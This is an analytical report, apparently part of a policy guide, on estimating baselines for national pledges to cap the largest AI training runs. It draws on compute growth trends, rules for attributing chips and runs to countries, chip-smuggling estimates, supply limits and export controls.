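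The argument over AlphaGo may also rest on an overestimate of its training compute. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which implies about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's newer list gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 230 times less. With that much compute, AlphaGo Zero would be an ordinary frontier model for 2017, and the 3.3× line would lose most of its support.

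The newer list still shows a slowdown. Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet four years earlier, which is growth of 11× a year. From GNMT to GPT-3, the record grew a little under 3× a year. Growth then sped up again, to the 4.8× a year of the ten-model fit. This looks more like a temporary slowdown in the late 2010s than a lasting change, but there are too few record holders to be sure.

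In a separate analysis of top models since 2018, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.2× a year, with similar results for the top 5, 10 and 15 models and for starting years from 2017 to 2019. It estimated that the growth came from developers each year using about 1.7 times as many chips, running them for 1.5 times as long, and getting 1.4 times as much speed from each. If runs keep lengthening at that pace, a 100-day run will become almost a year long in three years, so at least this source of growth cannot continue for long.

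For a pledge about the largest run, the best-supported rates are 4.2× for all frontier models since 2018 and 5× for frontier language models since 2020. The second is the better default now that nearly all the largest models are language models. An assessor should fix the rate, cut-off, starting year and version of the data before seeing how the pledge turns out. The version matters because the rules for including models change. Epoch AI's current citation threshold for notable models is 5,000, up from 1,000 in the 2024 study, and its rules now also admit models that cost more than $1 million to train.

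### Testing the method on the past

The size of GPT-4 is no test of a 4× to 5× rate, because GPT-4 was among the models used to estimate that rate. A fair test uses only what an analyst could have known beforehand. Epoch AI did this by going back to June 2020, just after OpenAI released GPT-3. Models released up to then gave a rate of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the top 10. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-4 came out 2.8 years later:

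3 × 10²³ × 3.2^2.8 ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

3 × 10²³ × 6.9^2.8 ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch estimates GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, well inside this range. By December 2023 the range had widened to between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶, which also included Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵.

This is a decent result for a method that uses only dates and sizes, but it would have been less useful for judging a pledge. An assessor following the largest runs would have chosen the 6.9× rate for frontier models and expected a model more than three times as large as GPT-4. The assessor would then have credited a pledge signed in May 2020 with a cut of about 70 percent. No government had made such a pledge, so the apparent cut came entirely from error in the baseline.

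The timing of a review can mislead in the same way. In August 2021 the largest known model was Jurassic-1-Jumbo, at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Even the slower of the two growth rates projected 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that month, so the frontier was again about 70 percent below the projection. Three weeks later Google released FLAN, which used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brought the frontier back within the projected range. Because the record rises in steps, reviewers who check just before a new one will mistake a gap between releases for restraint.

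OpenAI's 2018 analysis sets a much harsher test. OpenAI selected well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and found that the amount had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year, which OpenAI rounded to 10×. It warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end in the short term.

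Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, worked out where this trend should have been on the day OpenAI released GPT-3. They expressed it in petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day. The trend called for 20,000 of these, or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while GPT-3 took about 3,600. From then until the release of GPT-4 there was time for almost ten more doublings:

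1.7 × 10²⁴ × 2^(33.6 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

GPT-4 actually used about an eightieth of that, so against this baseline the world would have appeared to cut its largest training run's compute by 99 percent.

The miss is even larger if the projection starts from AlphaGo Zero. Using OpenAI's figure for that system, the same doubling time gives about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP for March 2023, or 4,000 times GPT-4's training compute. AlphaGo Zero was far above the fitted line, so a projection that starts from it stays above the line by the same factor.

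The failure of OpenAI's trend became obvious after about three years. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, plotted newer models on OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. A model on the trend line would have needed roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3.

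A simple cost calculation could have exposed the problem without waiting for new models. Lohn and Musser multiplied the projected compute by the price of renting Google's chips. On the 3.4-month trend, by June 2026 a single training run would cost more than annual US GDP. If the price of compute halved every two years, that would happen only 11 months later, in May 2027. They concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years, if it had not already. They were right that it would break, though compute kept growing fast. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

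The two tests differ mainly in their samples. OpenAI had a small set of prominent results from a period of unusually fast growth, and the last one was extreme. Epoch's two 2020 rates came from a much larger collection and happened to err in opposite directions. Neither extrapolation could have predicted a change in the trend itself, because extrapolation assumes continuity, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out.

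### The missing runs since early 2025

Any baseline drawn up today has to deal with a gap in the data on recent training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) noted that data on closed frontier models was limited beyond early 2025. Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Its data insights up to early December 2026 include new figures on chips, spending and AI use, but none on a larger run.

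At 5× a year, the largest run in the world should have grown from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to about 5 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. Newer figures for individual models are mostly guesses. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for frontier runs in 2026, which is less than Grok 4 used. Some informal estimates, based on the chips developers had available, put the largest models of 2026 a little above 10²⁷.

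Epoch AI updated its page in November 2026, but the data behind the headline rate of 5× a year seem to stop in late 2025 or early 2026, so the rate does not fill the gap for more recent models. According to the page, the top-5 trend has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at 5× a year. Growth at that rate from the start of 2020 to November 2026 would be about 60,000-fold. The 10,000 is a round number, so the estimated end date is approximate.

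It is possible that nobody has trained a model much larger than Grok 4. By December 2026, 17 months had passed since its release, but there have been similar gaps before. A much larger model took 15 months to appear after GPT-3 and 14 months after Gemini Ultra. Developers also moved effort from pre-training to post-training in 2025.

The other possibility is that larger models exist but their developers have not published enough for anyone to estimate their size. Epoch AI calculated that, on existing trends, there would be around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Its list of notable models up to September 2025 includes three that large. The hardware for a training run on the trend line also exists. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. At 30 percent of peak speed, the whole site could perform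 5 × 10²⁷ operations in a little over four months.

AI developers' total computing resources appear to have kept growing after 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that spending on compute was growing by 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Spending is only a rough guide to the number of operations performed, because chips keep improving while rental prices, according to Epoch's May article, rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. Totals for a whole developer also don't show how large any single run was.

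Fitting a new line to only the models that have recent estimates would be a serious mistake, because the missing models are not a random sample. Epoch AI lists seven models after Grok 4, and the largest of them used 3 percent as much compute as Grok 4. Growth rates from public models can also be unstable. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) found that the median training compute of notable models rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024, but only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. Depending on which rate sets the baseline, almost any pledge could look empty (1.35× a year) or very ambitious (48×).

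The last well-supported point on the frontier is currently from July 2025, so a projection should start there and state that date. A year and a half without a larger known run is not evidence of restraint. A government that wants credit for a pledge could complete its own part of the record by having its developers report the compute of their largest runs since the start of 2025, including those for unreleased models.

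## Assign compute to countries

To turn a growth rate for the world's largest training runs into a baseline for one country, the assessor needs an attribution rule that assigns each training run or chip to a country. The choice of rule matters because many companies rent chips, often in another country.

Published figures rely on four rules. One assigns each training run to the country where its developer has its headquarters. The other three assign each chip to the country where it is located, the home country of the company that owns it, or the home country of the company that uses it.

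### One cluster under four rules

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, cannot get Nvidia's newest chips in China. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes a plan for ByteDance to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia instead. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aolani Cloud will formally own and operate the cluster. Aolani's founding investors include a Singapore venture-capital firm.

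A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the cluster amounts to roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 30 percent of peak speed for 100 days, it could train a very large model:

90,000 × 100 days × 86,400 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 55 times the training compute of Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Attribution rule | What it assigns | Country |
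| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's headquarters | A training run of up to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | China |
| Location of the chips | 90,000 H100-equivalents | Malaysia |
| Owner of the chips | 90,000 H100-equivalents | Malaysia, or Singapore if the assessor looks at the investors |
| User of the chips | 90,000 H100-equivalents | China |

The user rule adds 90,000 H100-equivalents to China's chip total, while the location and owner rules add none. The headquarters rule also credits China, but only once ByteDance trains a model. ByteDance reportedly wants the cluster for research outside China and for serving customers worldwide. If most of the chips go to serving customers, the user rule will still count all of them, while the headquarters rule will count only the models that ByteDance trains.

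A company can change its apparent country by renting compute through a foreign subsidiary. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and bring the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* adds that the engineers' company had used the data centre before, under a rental agreement signed by its Singapore subsidiary. When Singapore tightened its controls, the data-centre company asked its client to register in Malaysia. An assessor who looked only at the contracts would have recorded the user's country as Singapore and then Malaysia, but never China. The user rule therefore has to assign a subsidiary's compute to its parent company's country.

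The headquarters rule also needs to specify whether a lab's own headquarters or its parent company's counts. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Its Gemini 1.0 Ultra set the world record for training compute in December 2023, and the choice of headquarters determines whether that record is assigned to Britain or the United States.

Companies now rent compute abroad often enough to affect national totals. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. American law allows these rentals.

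### National shares by location, owner and user

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) has the best-documented figures on where AI compute is located. It estimates that about 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance was in the United States in March 2025 and 15 percent was in China. The estimates are based on about 500 systems built since 2019, which the researchers found in company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources. When it began operating, each system had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer.

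Pilz and colleagues' dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. With so little coverage, one new system can noticeably change a country's share. China's share in the data rose from about 20 percent in 2019 to 40 percent in early 2022, then fell to 15 percent, and the researchers do not know whether the rise was real. They trust the overall split between countries more because they could check it against other data. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used similar data from Epoch AI, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

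Even the size of the American lead depends on the unit. The American systems in the dataset had about five times the performance of the Chinese ones in 16-bit arithmetic, a standard format for AI training. The lead was almost eightfold in H100-equivalents (850,000 to 110,000), because that unit gives more weight to chips that can also do faster 8-bit arithmetic.

Customs records offer another way to locate chips. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The method works because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and ship them from there (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share is 18 percent by number of chips, since many of its chips are less powerful. In the first half of 2026 alone, the American share was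 78 percent.

This method covers far more of the market than a search for public announcements, but it relies on honest declarations. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An assessor using Malaysia's records would therefore assign to Malaysia about $3 billion of servers that Chinese customs had recorded as arriving in China.

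Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 percent. Epoch took estimates of total sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips and divided them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own research on data centres.

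The American share by ownership must be higher than 71 percent, because other American companies also own chips. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the big American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and it counts rented chips as the cloud company's. One of the largest clusters available to ByteDance is a joint project with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. If Oracle owns those chips, they count towards the American 71 percent, even though a Chinese company uses them in Malaysia. The Chinese figure leaves out these rented chips and smuggled ones.

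The user rule has the least evidence. Epoch AI's median figures for five American developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but it has none for Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* fills some of this gap by adding up every source of compute available to Chinese companies. Its estimates show how much the total depends on the rule. The shares below use Epoch's world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

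| What counts as China's compute | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips bought legally or made in China | 1.36 million | 7% |
| All chips in China, including smuggled ones | 1.82 million | 9% |
| All chips available to Chinese companies, including those rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The first row is close to Epoch's ownership figure. Most of the difference comes from smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, which ChinaTalk included and Epoch did not. Without them, ChinaTalk's figure drops to about 6 percent.

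The last row is much less certain. ChinaTalk estimates rented chips at about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate comes from a simulation that combines guesses about the size of known clusters with a multiplier for clusters nobody has found. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That is hard to reconcile with the reports of Alibaba and ByteDance training in Southeast Asia. Distance slows communication between the engineers and the cluster, but most of the traffic during training is between chips inside the cluster.

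In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers did not share their numbers until they had finished. The second writer says their own estimate involved more guesswork, and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

An assessor must use the same rule for the baseline and the later review. If a baseline for China counted all the chips available to Chinese companies and the review counted only the chips in China, the total would fall by 36 percent even if the companies still had the same chips available.

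### Chips smuggled into China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips make up about a third of the compute in China at the median estimate and more than half at the top of the interval.

To estimate how much compute was smuggled, Epoch first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025. The total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about 90% of it from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed. Epoch then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000.

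The other calculation started from the black market inside China. Epoch multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sold in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use vendors. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. This gave a median of 700,000.

The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on quantities that nobody has measured. Epoch assumed that 10 to 80 percent of smuggling is detected, with a central value of 25 percent based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. A single discovery can also change an estimate considerably. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of the Supermicro case.

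ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 and an earlier Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024 fall in a similar range. They offer less confirmation than three independent studies would, because Epoch modelled its black-market calculation on the CNAS study and ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as its starting point.

Epoch estimates that the smuggled stock grew about fourfold during 2025, from 159,000 to 663,000 H100-equivalents. An assessor who leaves it out will understate China's total and may also understate its growth. The end-of-2025 figure is already out of date. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to show that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, including through purchases by universities.

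### Headquarters and joint models

The headquarters rule avoids much of this uncertainty. When a developer publishes its model's design, analysts can calculate the training compute without knowing who owned the chips or where they were. DeepSeek-R1, for example, counts as a Chinese model regardless of whose chips were used to train it or where.

Under this rule, the United States again leads by a wide margin. By early 2025, American companies had trained 18 of the 25 largest models on record, according to Pilz and colleagues. A count of models can understate the gap in compute, though. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives Stanford University's latest count as 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. But the American models Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 together took about 110 times as much training compute as the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1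 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up training compute instead of counting models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The calculation leaves out models without a compute estimate, including some leading American ones, so it probably understates the American share for recent years.

Some models have developers in more than one country, and analysts count them in different ways. Poleg divides such a model's compute equally among the countries involved, so a model by two American companies and one Chinese company counts half for each country. Epoch AI, in its analysis of Chinese growth, counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers had its headquarters in China.

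Dividing a joint training run equally among the countries involved works for calculating shares of a world total, because it counts each operation once, but it does not work for a limit on the largest run. Suppose two countries each promise to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP per run, and a company from each jointly trains a model with 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Equal division assigns each country 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the limit, even though the run used almost twice the compute that either country promised to allow. For this kind of pledge, the whole run should count for every country involved.

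For pledges about the largest run, the headquarters rule is the best default because it has the longest record and a developer cannot escape it by renting chips abroad. Its main weakness is that a company's home government may have limited power over what the company does elsewhere. Neither a company's headquarters nor its production site is enough to establish government control, according to *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), which compares these links across 47 countries and territories. A state making a pledge about the largest run would therefore have to show that its law covers training by its companies overseas. A pledge about data centres should use the location rule, since a government can refuse permits or electricity to any data centre on its territory, whoever owns it.

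### Growth rates for China and the rest of the world

The only published comparison of growth in training compute between China and other countries also uses the headquarters rule. Epoch AI made the comparison in January 2025. It used a larger database than its list of notable models because Chinese models had been less likely to qualify as notable. The database had dates and compute estimates for 485 models developed in China and 1,748 developed elsewhere.

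Epoch divided models into Chinese and non-Chinese groups and selected those that ranked in the top 10 of their group when released. It then kept only language models and multimodal models, which also handle images or other media, leaving 49 Chinese models and 60 others. It fitted a line to the training compute of each group, allowing the line to bend or jump once. The preferred line for China bends in October 2021 and then rises by 2.9× a year. The line for the rest of the world is straight and rises by 4.8× a year.

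The shape of the fitted trend line matters a good deal. Epoch normally chose the shape with the lowest BIC score. When two scores differed by less than 2, it compared their prediction errors, and if those were also close, it chose the simpler shape. Using BIC alone would have given China a jump in April 2021 and growth of 3.5× a year afterwards. Epoch also reported rates for the largest model in each group.

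| Fit | China | Elsewhere | China over three years | Elsewhere over three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10, preferred fit | 2.9× | 4.8× | 24× | 111× |
| Top 10, lowest BIC | 3.5× | 4.3× | 43× | 80× |
| Largest model | 3.1× | 4.2× | 30× | 74× |

All three fits show slower growth in China, and American export controls on chips are one possible reason. The fits differ on how fast the gap was widening. Over three years, it would grow 4.5-fold under the preferred fit but less than twofold under the fit with the lowest BIC score.

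The data also has some weaknesses. Epoch's researchers have more trouble finding models described only in Chinese, although they think they have missed few of the largest. They also had to estimate the compute of 11 important models, including GPT-4o, from benchmark scores, but this made no noticeable difference to the results. The "elsewhere" group covers every country except China, so its growth rate only approximates that of the United States.

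Epoch does not appear to have repeated the analysis. Its page on the geopolitics of AI, updated in November 2026, has newer work on Chinese chips and data centres but no new growth rate for Chinese training runs. Two Chinese models from 2025 allow a rough check. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November, took only about 5 percent more compute than DeepSeek-R1, from January. At 2.9× a year, compute should have grown about 2.4-fold in between. The two models are well known but not necessarily China's largest, so they are weak evidence that Chinese growth has slowed, and they don't suggest that it has caught up with growth in the rest of the world.

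The chip data support this. China's share of company-owned chips has been falling, and the American share of new compute has been rising. Rented chips might offset some of this, but nobody has a long enough data series to tell. Until someone fits a new trend line, an assessor could assume growth of 2.9× a year for China and also show the result at 3.5×.

### Countries that have trained no frontier model

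Most countries have never trained a frontier model, so they have no frontier trend to extrapolate. An assessor could borrow a growth rate from elsewhere and apply it to the country's largest model, however small. Suppose that model took 10²² FLOP and the government promises that no training run will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP for three years. At 5× a year, the country would need almost six years to reach the limit. At 9.5× a year, the catch-up rate for early language models, it would need about four, so the pledge would not constrain it at either rate.

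A sudden purchase could make this calculation wrong. A government or company with enough money could buy a large cluster and go from no serious training to a frontier run in a year or two. Pilz and colleagues mention investments in national AI infrastructure by France, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, though most were small by American standards.

Existing capacity is a poor guide to whether this will happen. The European Union systems in the dataset add up to 50,000 H100-equivalents. Together, they could in theory have trained a model with about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, but they were separate systems built for many different users. A baseline for such a country should include a large run only if there is evidence that someone was going to carry it out, such as chips on order, a power supply and a developer with the money for the run. A government announcement is not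 enough, because a government could announce a project just to get credit for cancelling it.

A country that hosts data centres for foreign companies can pledge more. Malaysia, for example, could promise to limit the chips on its territory or the training runs that foreigners carry out there. The Carnegie Endowment expects the Southeast Asian data-centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030, and says Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing power in contracts lasting five to seven years. Contracts signed before a pledge would be better evidence of the baseline than a trend line, because they record what particular companies had already agreed to do.

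But a cut by a host country may not reduce the world total. If Malaysia turned away the ByteDance cluster, Malaysia's total under the location rule would be 90,000 H100-equivalents below the baseline, but ByteDance could rent the same number of chips in Indonesia. If ByteDance didn't replace the chips elsewhere, China's total under the user rule would also be 90,000 lower, and both governments could claim credit for the same reduction. Reviewers adding up pledges from several countries therefore need to apply one rule to all of them.

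For other countries that might pledge to restrict their chip industries, a baseline would have to track the chips that leave the country instead of the compute on its territory. Vietnam hosts plants that assemble and test chips, and Taiwan packages nearly all the world's advanced AI chips. Either government could affect frontier training far more by restricting these industries than by limiting its own AI developers.

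## Adjust each country's line for supply limits and policies already in force

Projecting a line from a country's starting level and growth rate assumes that developers will keep finding more chips, money and time for each run. If any of these becomes scarce, the country's largest run will fall below the line whatever its government does, and reviewers will wrongly credit the government with restraint. Another country's policies can have the same effect.

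### How long each source of growth can last

On a logarithmic scale, more chips (about 1.7× a year) account for about 40 percent of the growth in training compute since 2018, longer training runs (1.5×) for a third and faster chips (1.4×) for the rest. Among the top 5 models alone, Epoch AI attributes nearly half of the growth to the number of chips. Developers may also have learned to use more of each chip's peak speed, but the estimated gain is only 1.1× a year and is based on just the 22 models with available data.

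Faster chips look fairly safe for a three-year pledge, since Nvidia plans another generation for 2028. Longer runs will probably stop helping much sooner. During a long run, a developer is stuck with the chips and methods it started with, while rivals who start later can use better ones. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. The value of a run of length L is then proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35× a year, and that better algorithms add a further 3×:

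L = 1 ÷ (ln 1.35 + ln 3) ≈ 0.715 years ≈ 8.6 months

Epoch's central estimate for the longest sensible training run is 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. In a sample of 38 large language models released since 2020, training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On that trend, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, but the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, so the lengthening may already have ended.

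If training runs stopped getting longer, compute growth of 5× a year would fall to 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6×. An assessor should take both rates from similar models. Here, the 5× growth in compute and the 1.4× growth in run length both describe top 5 language models since 2020. For all frontier models since 2018, compute grew 4.2× a year and run length grew 1.5×, which leaves only about 2.7× without longer runs.

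Developers could make up for the lost time by training on more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run across several clusters. Whether they can depends on chip supply.

### Room to grow in the world's chip supply

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If the largest run grows 5× a year and the stock 3×, the run's share of the stock grows by two-thirds every year, and it rises tenfold in about four and a half years:

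ln 10 ÷ ln(5 ÷ 3) ≈ 4.5 years

This calculation assumes that run length stays constant. While runs are still lengthening by 1.4× a year, the cluster needs to grow only 3.6× a year to keep the run on trend, and its share takes about 13 years to rise tenfold. Chip supply therefore becomes a much tighter limit once runs stop lengthening.

A run on the 5× trend line would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026. About 2 million H100-equivalents could complete it in 100 days at 30 percent of peak speed. If the world's stock triples again in 2026, to about 60 million, the run would need a little over 3 percent of it. Three years later, a run on the trend line would need about 15 percent if the stock kept tripling each year and runs stopped getting longer. The world would have enough chips, but a single developer would have to use as large a share of them for one run as OpenAI used for all its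 work at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis estimates how soon the leading developers could use up this room to grow. It assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and that their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples. Their share would then double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five. The five developers with the most compute started with just under half of the world's total, so at the same rates they would run out of room in about two and a half years.

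Epoch calls this a naïve illustration, and the starting share is uncertain. Chip sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Long-term contracts also tie up many of the chips that other companies use.

Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock. Speeding up that growth would require faster chip production, which would take a great deal of money. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product, and already consumed most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. Epoch calculates that sustaining 4× growth would require investment to more than double every year, even with chips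 getting cheaper. Just doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Growth could nevertheless continue through a three-year pledge. Leading developers can take over chips from weaker ones, as Anthropic did when it agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic could afford this because its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. Even if investment stopped growing, the stock of chips would keep rising for years. A developer can also put more of its own compute into the final training run. Since final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, raising that share to half would allow a one-time fivefold increase without any new chips.

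The second state in the opening example shows how much these limits affect the verdict on a pledge. Its largest training run used 10²⁶ FLOP at signing, and it promised not to exceed 10²⁷ for three years.

| Assumption about growth | Growth a year | Largest run after three years (FLOP) | Cut under a 10²⁷ limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The past trend continues | 5× | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 92% |
| Runs stop lengthening | 3.57× | 4.6 × 10²⁷ | 78% |
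| Runs grow only as fast as the world's stock | 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 63% |
| Only chip speed improves | 1.4× | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | none |

The last row applies only if developers stop adding chips altogether, which would probably require a financial crash. For a country at the frontier, the better default is the faster rate until May 2027 and the second row's rate after that. This gives 52-fold growth over the three years from December 2026, instead of 125-fold.

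### How many chips China can get

China's developers face a tighter limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's largest AI chipmaker, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would total 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will ship.

At that pace, Huawei would produce about 3 million H100-equivalents in 2028. But about two-fifths of the computing power it will produce in 2026 depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Some of this memory was smuggled, and the rest comes from a stockpile Chinese companies built before American controls took effect. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese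 memory production, it could produce 12 to 18 million in 2030.

Forecasts of supply can be badly wrong too. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported that Huawei was aiming for 400,000 chips that year and warned that it might make fewer. Epoch's later estimate for 2025 is twice the target.

A national chip total does not by itself limit the largest run, because no developer gets all the chips. The assessor has to estimate how many one developer could devote to a single run. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several big Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in recent months. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so one of these batches could support a run of:

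10,000 chips × 100 days × 86,400 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A line that starts from Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and grows at China's measured rate of 2.9× a year would pass this ceiling in mid-2027. After that, a developer with no other chips would fall below the line even if it did nothing to restrain its training.

The biggest companies have other chips, so their ceiling is higher. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. In theory, these could train a model with 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a level the same line would not reach until mid-2029. The real ceiling is probably lower, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back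 to Nvidia chips.

For each year of the pledge, the baseline should be the lower of the trend and the supply ceiling. If the ceiling is above the trend in every year, supply limits don't change the baseline.

### Export controls in China's baseline

Nvidia supplied about 90 percent of China's AI compute before the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, according to Blablová and Rahman. The controls have therefore affected nearly everything a Chinese baseline measures, and they keep changing. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had approved for China. McGuire calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029.

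The US government began reviewing licence applications individually in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive said the company was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

Two days later, new US restrictions on renting chips abroad took effect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said they were meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls through data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or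 with an ultimate parent there.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. A cluster that size could do about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, less than half the compute used to train Kimi K2 Thinking. The cluster that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia is about 120 times the threshold. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. By ChinaTalk's estimates, about a third of Chinese companies' compute is abroad, so licence refusals could considerably lower China's total under the user rule.

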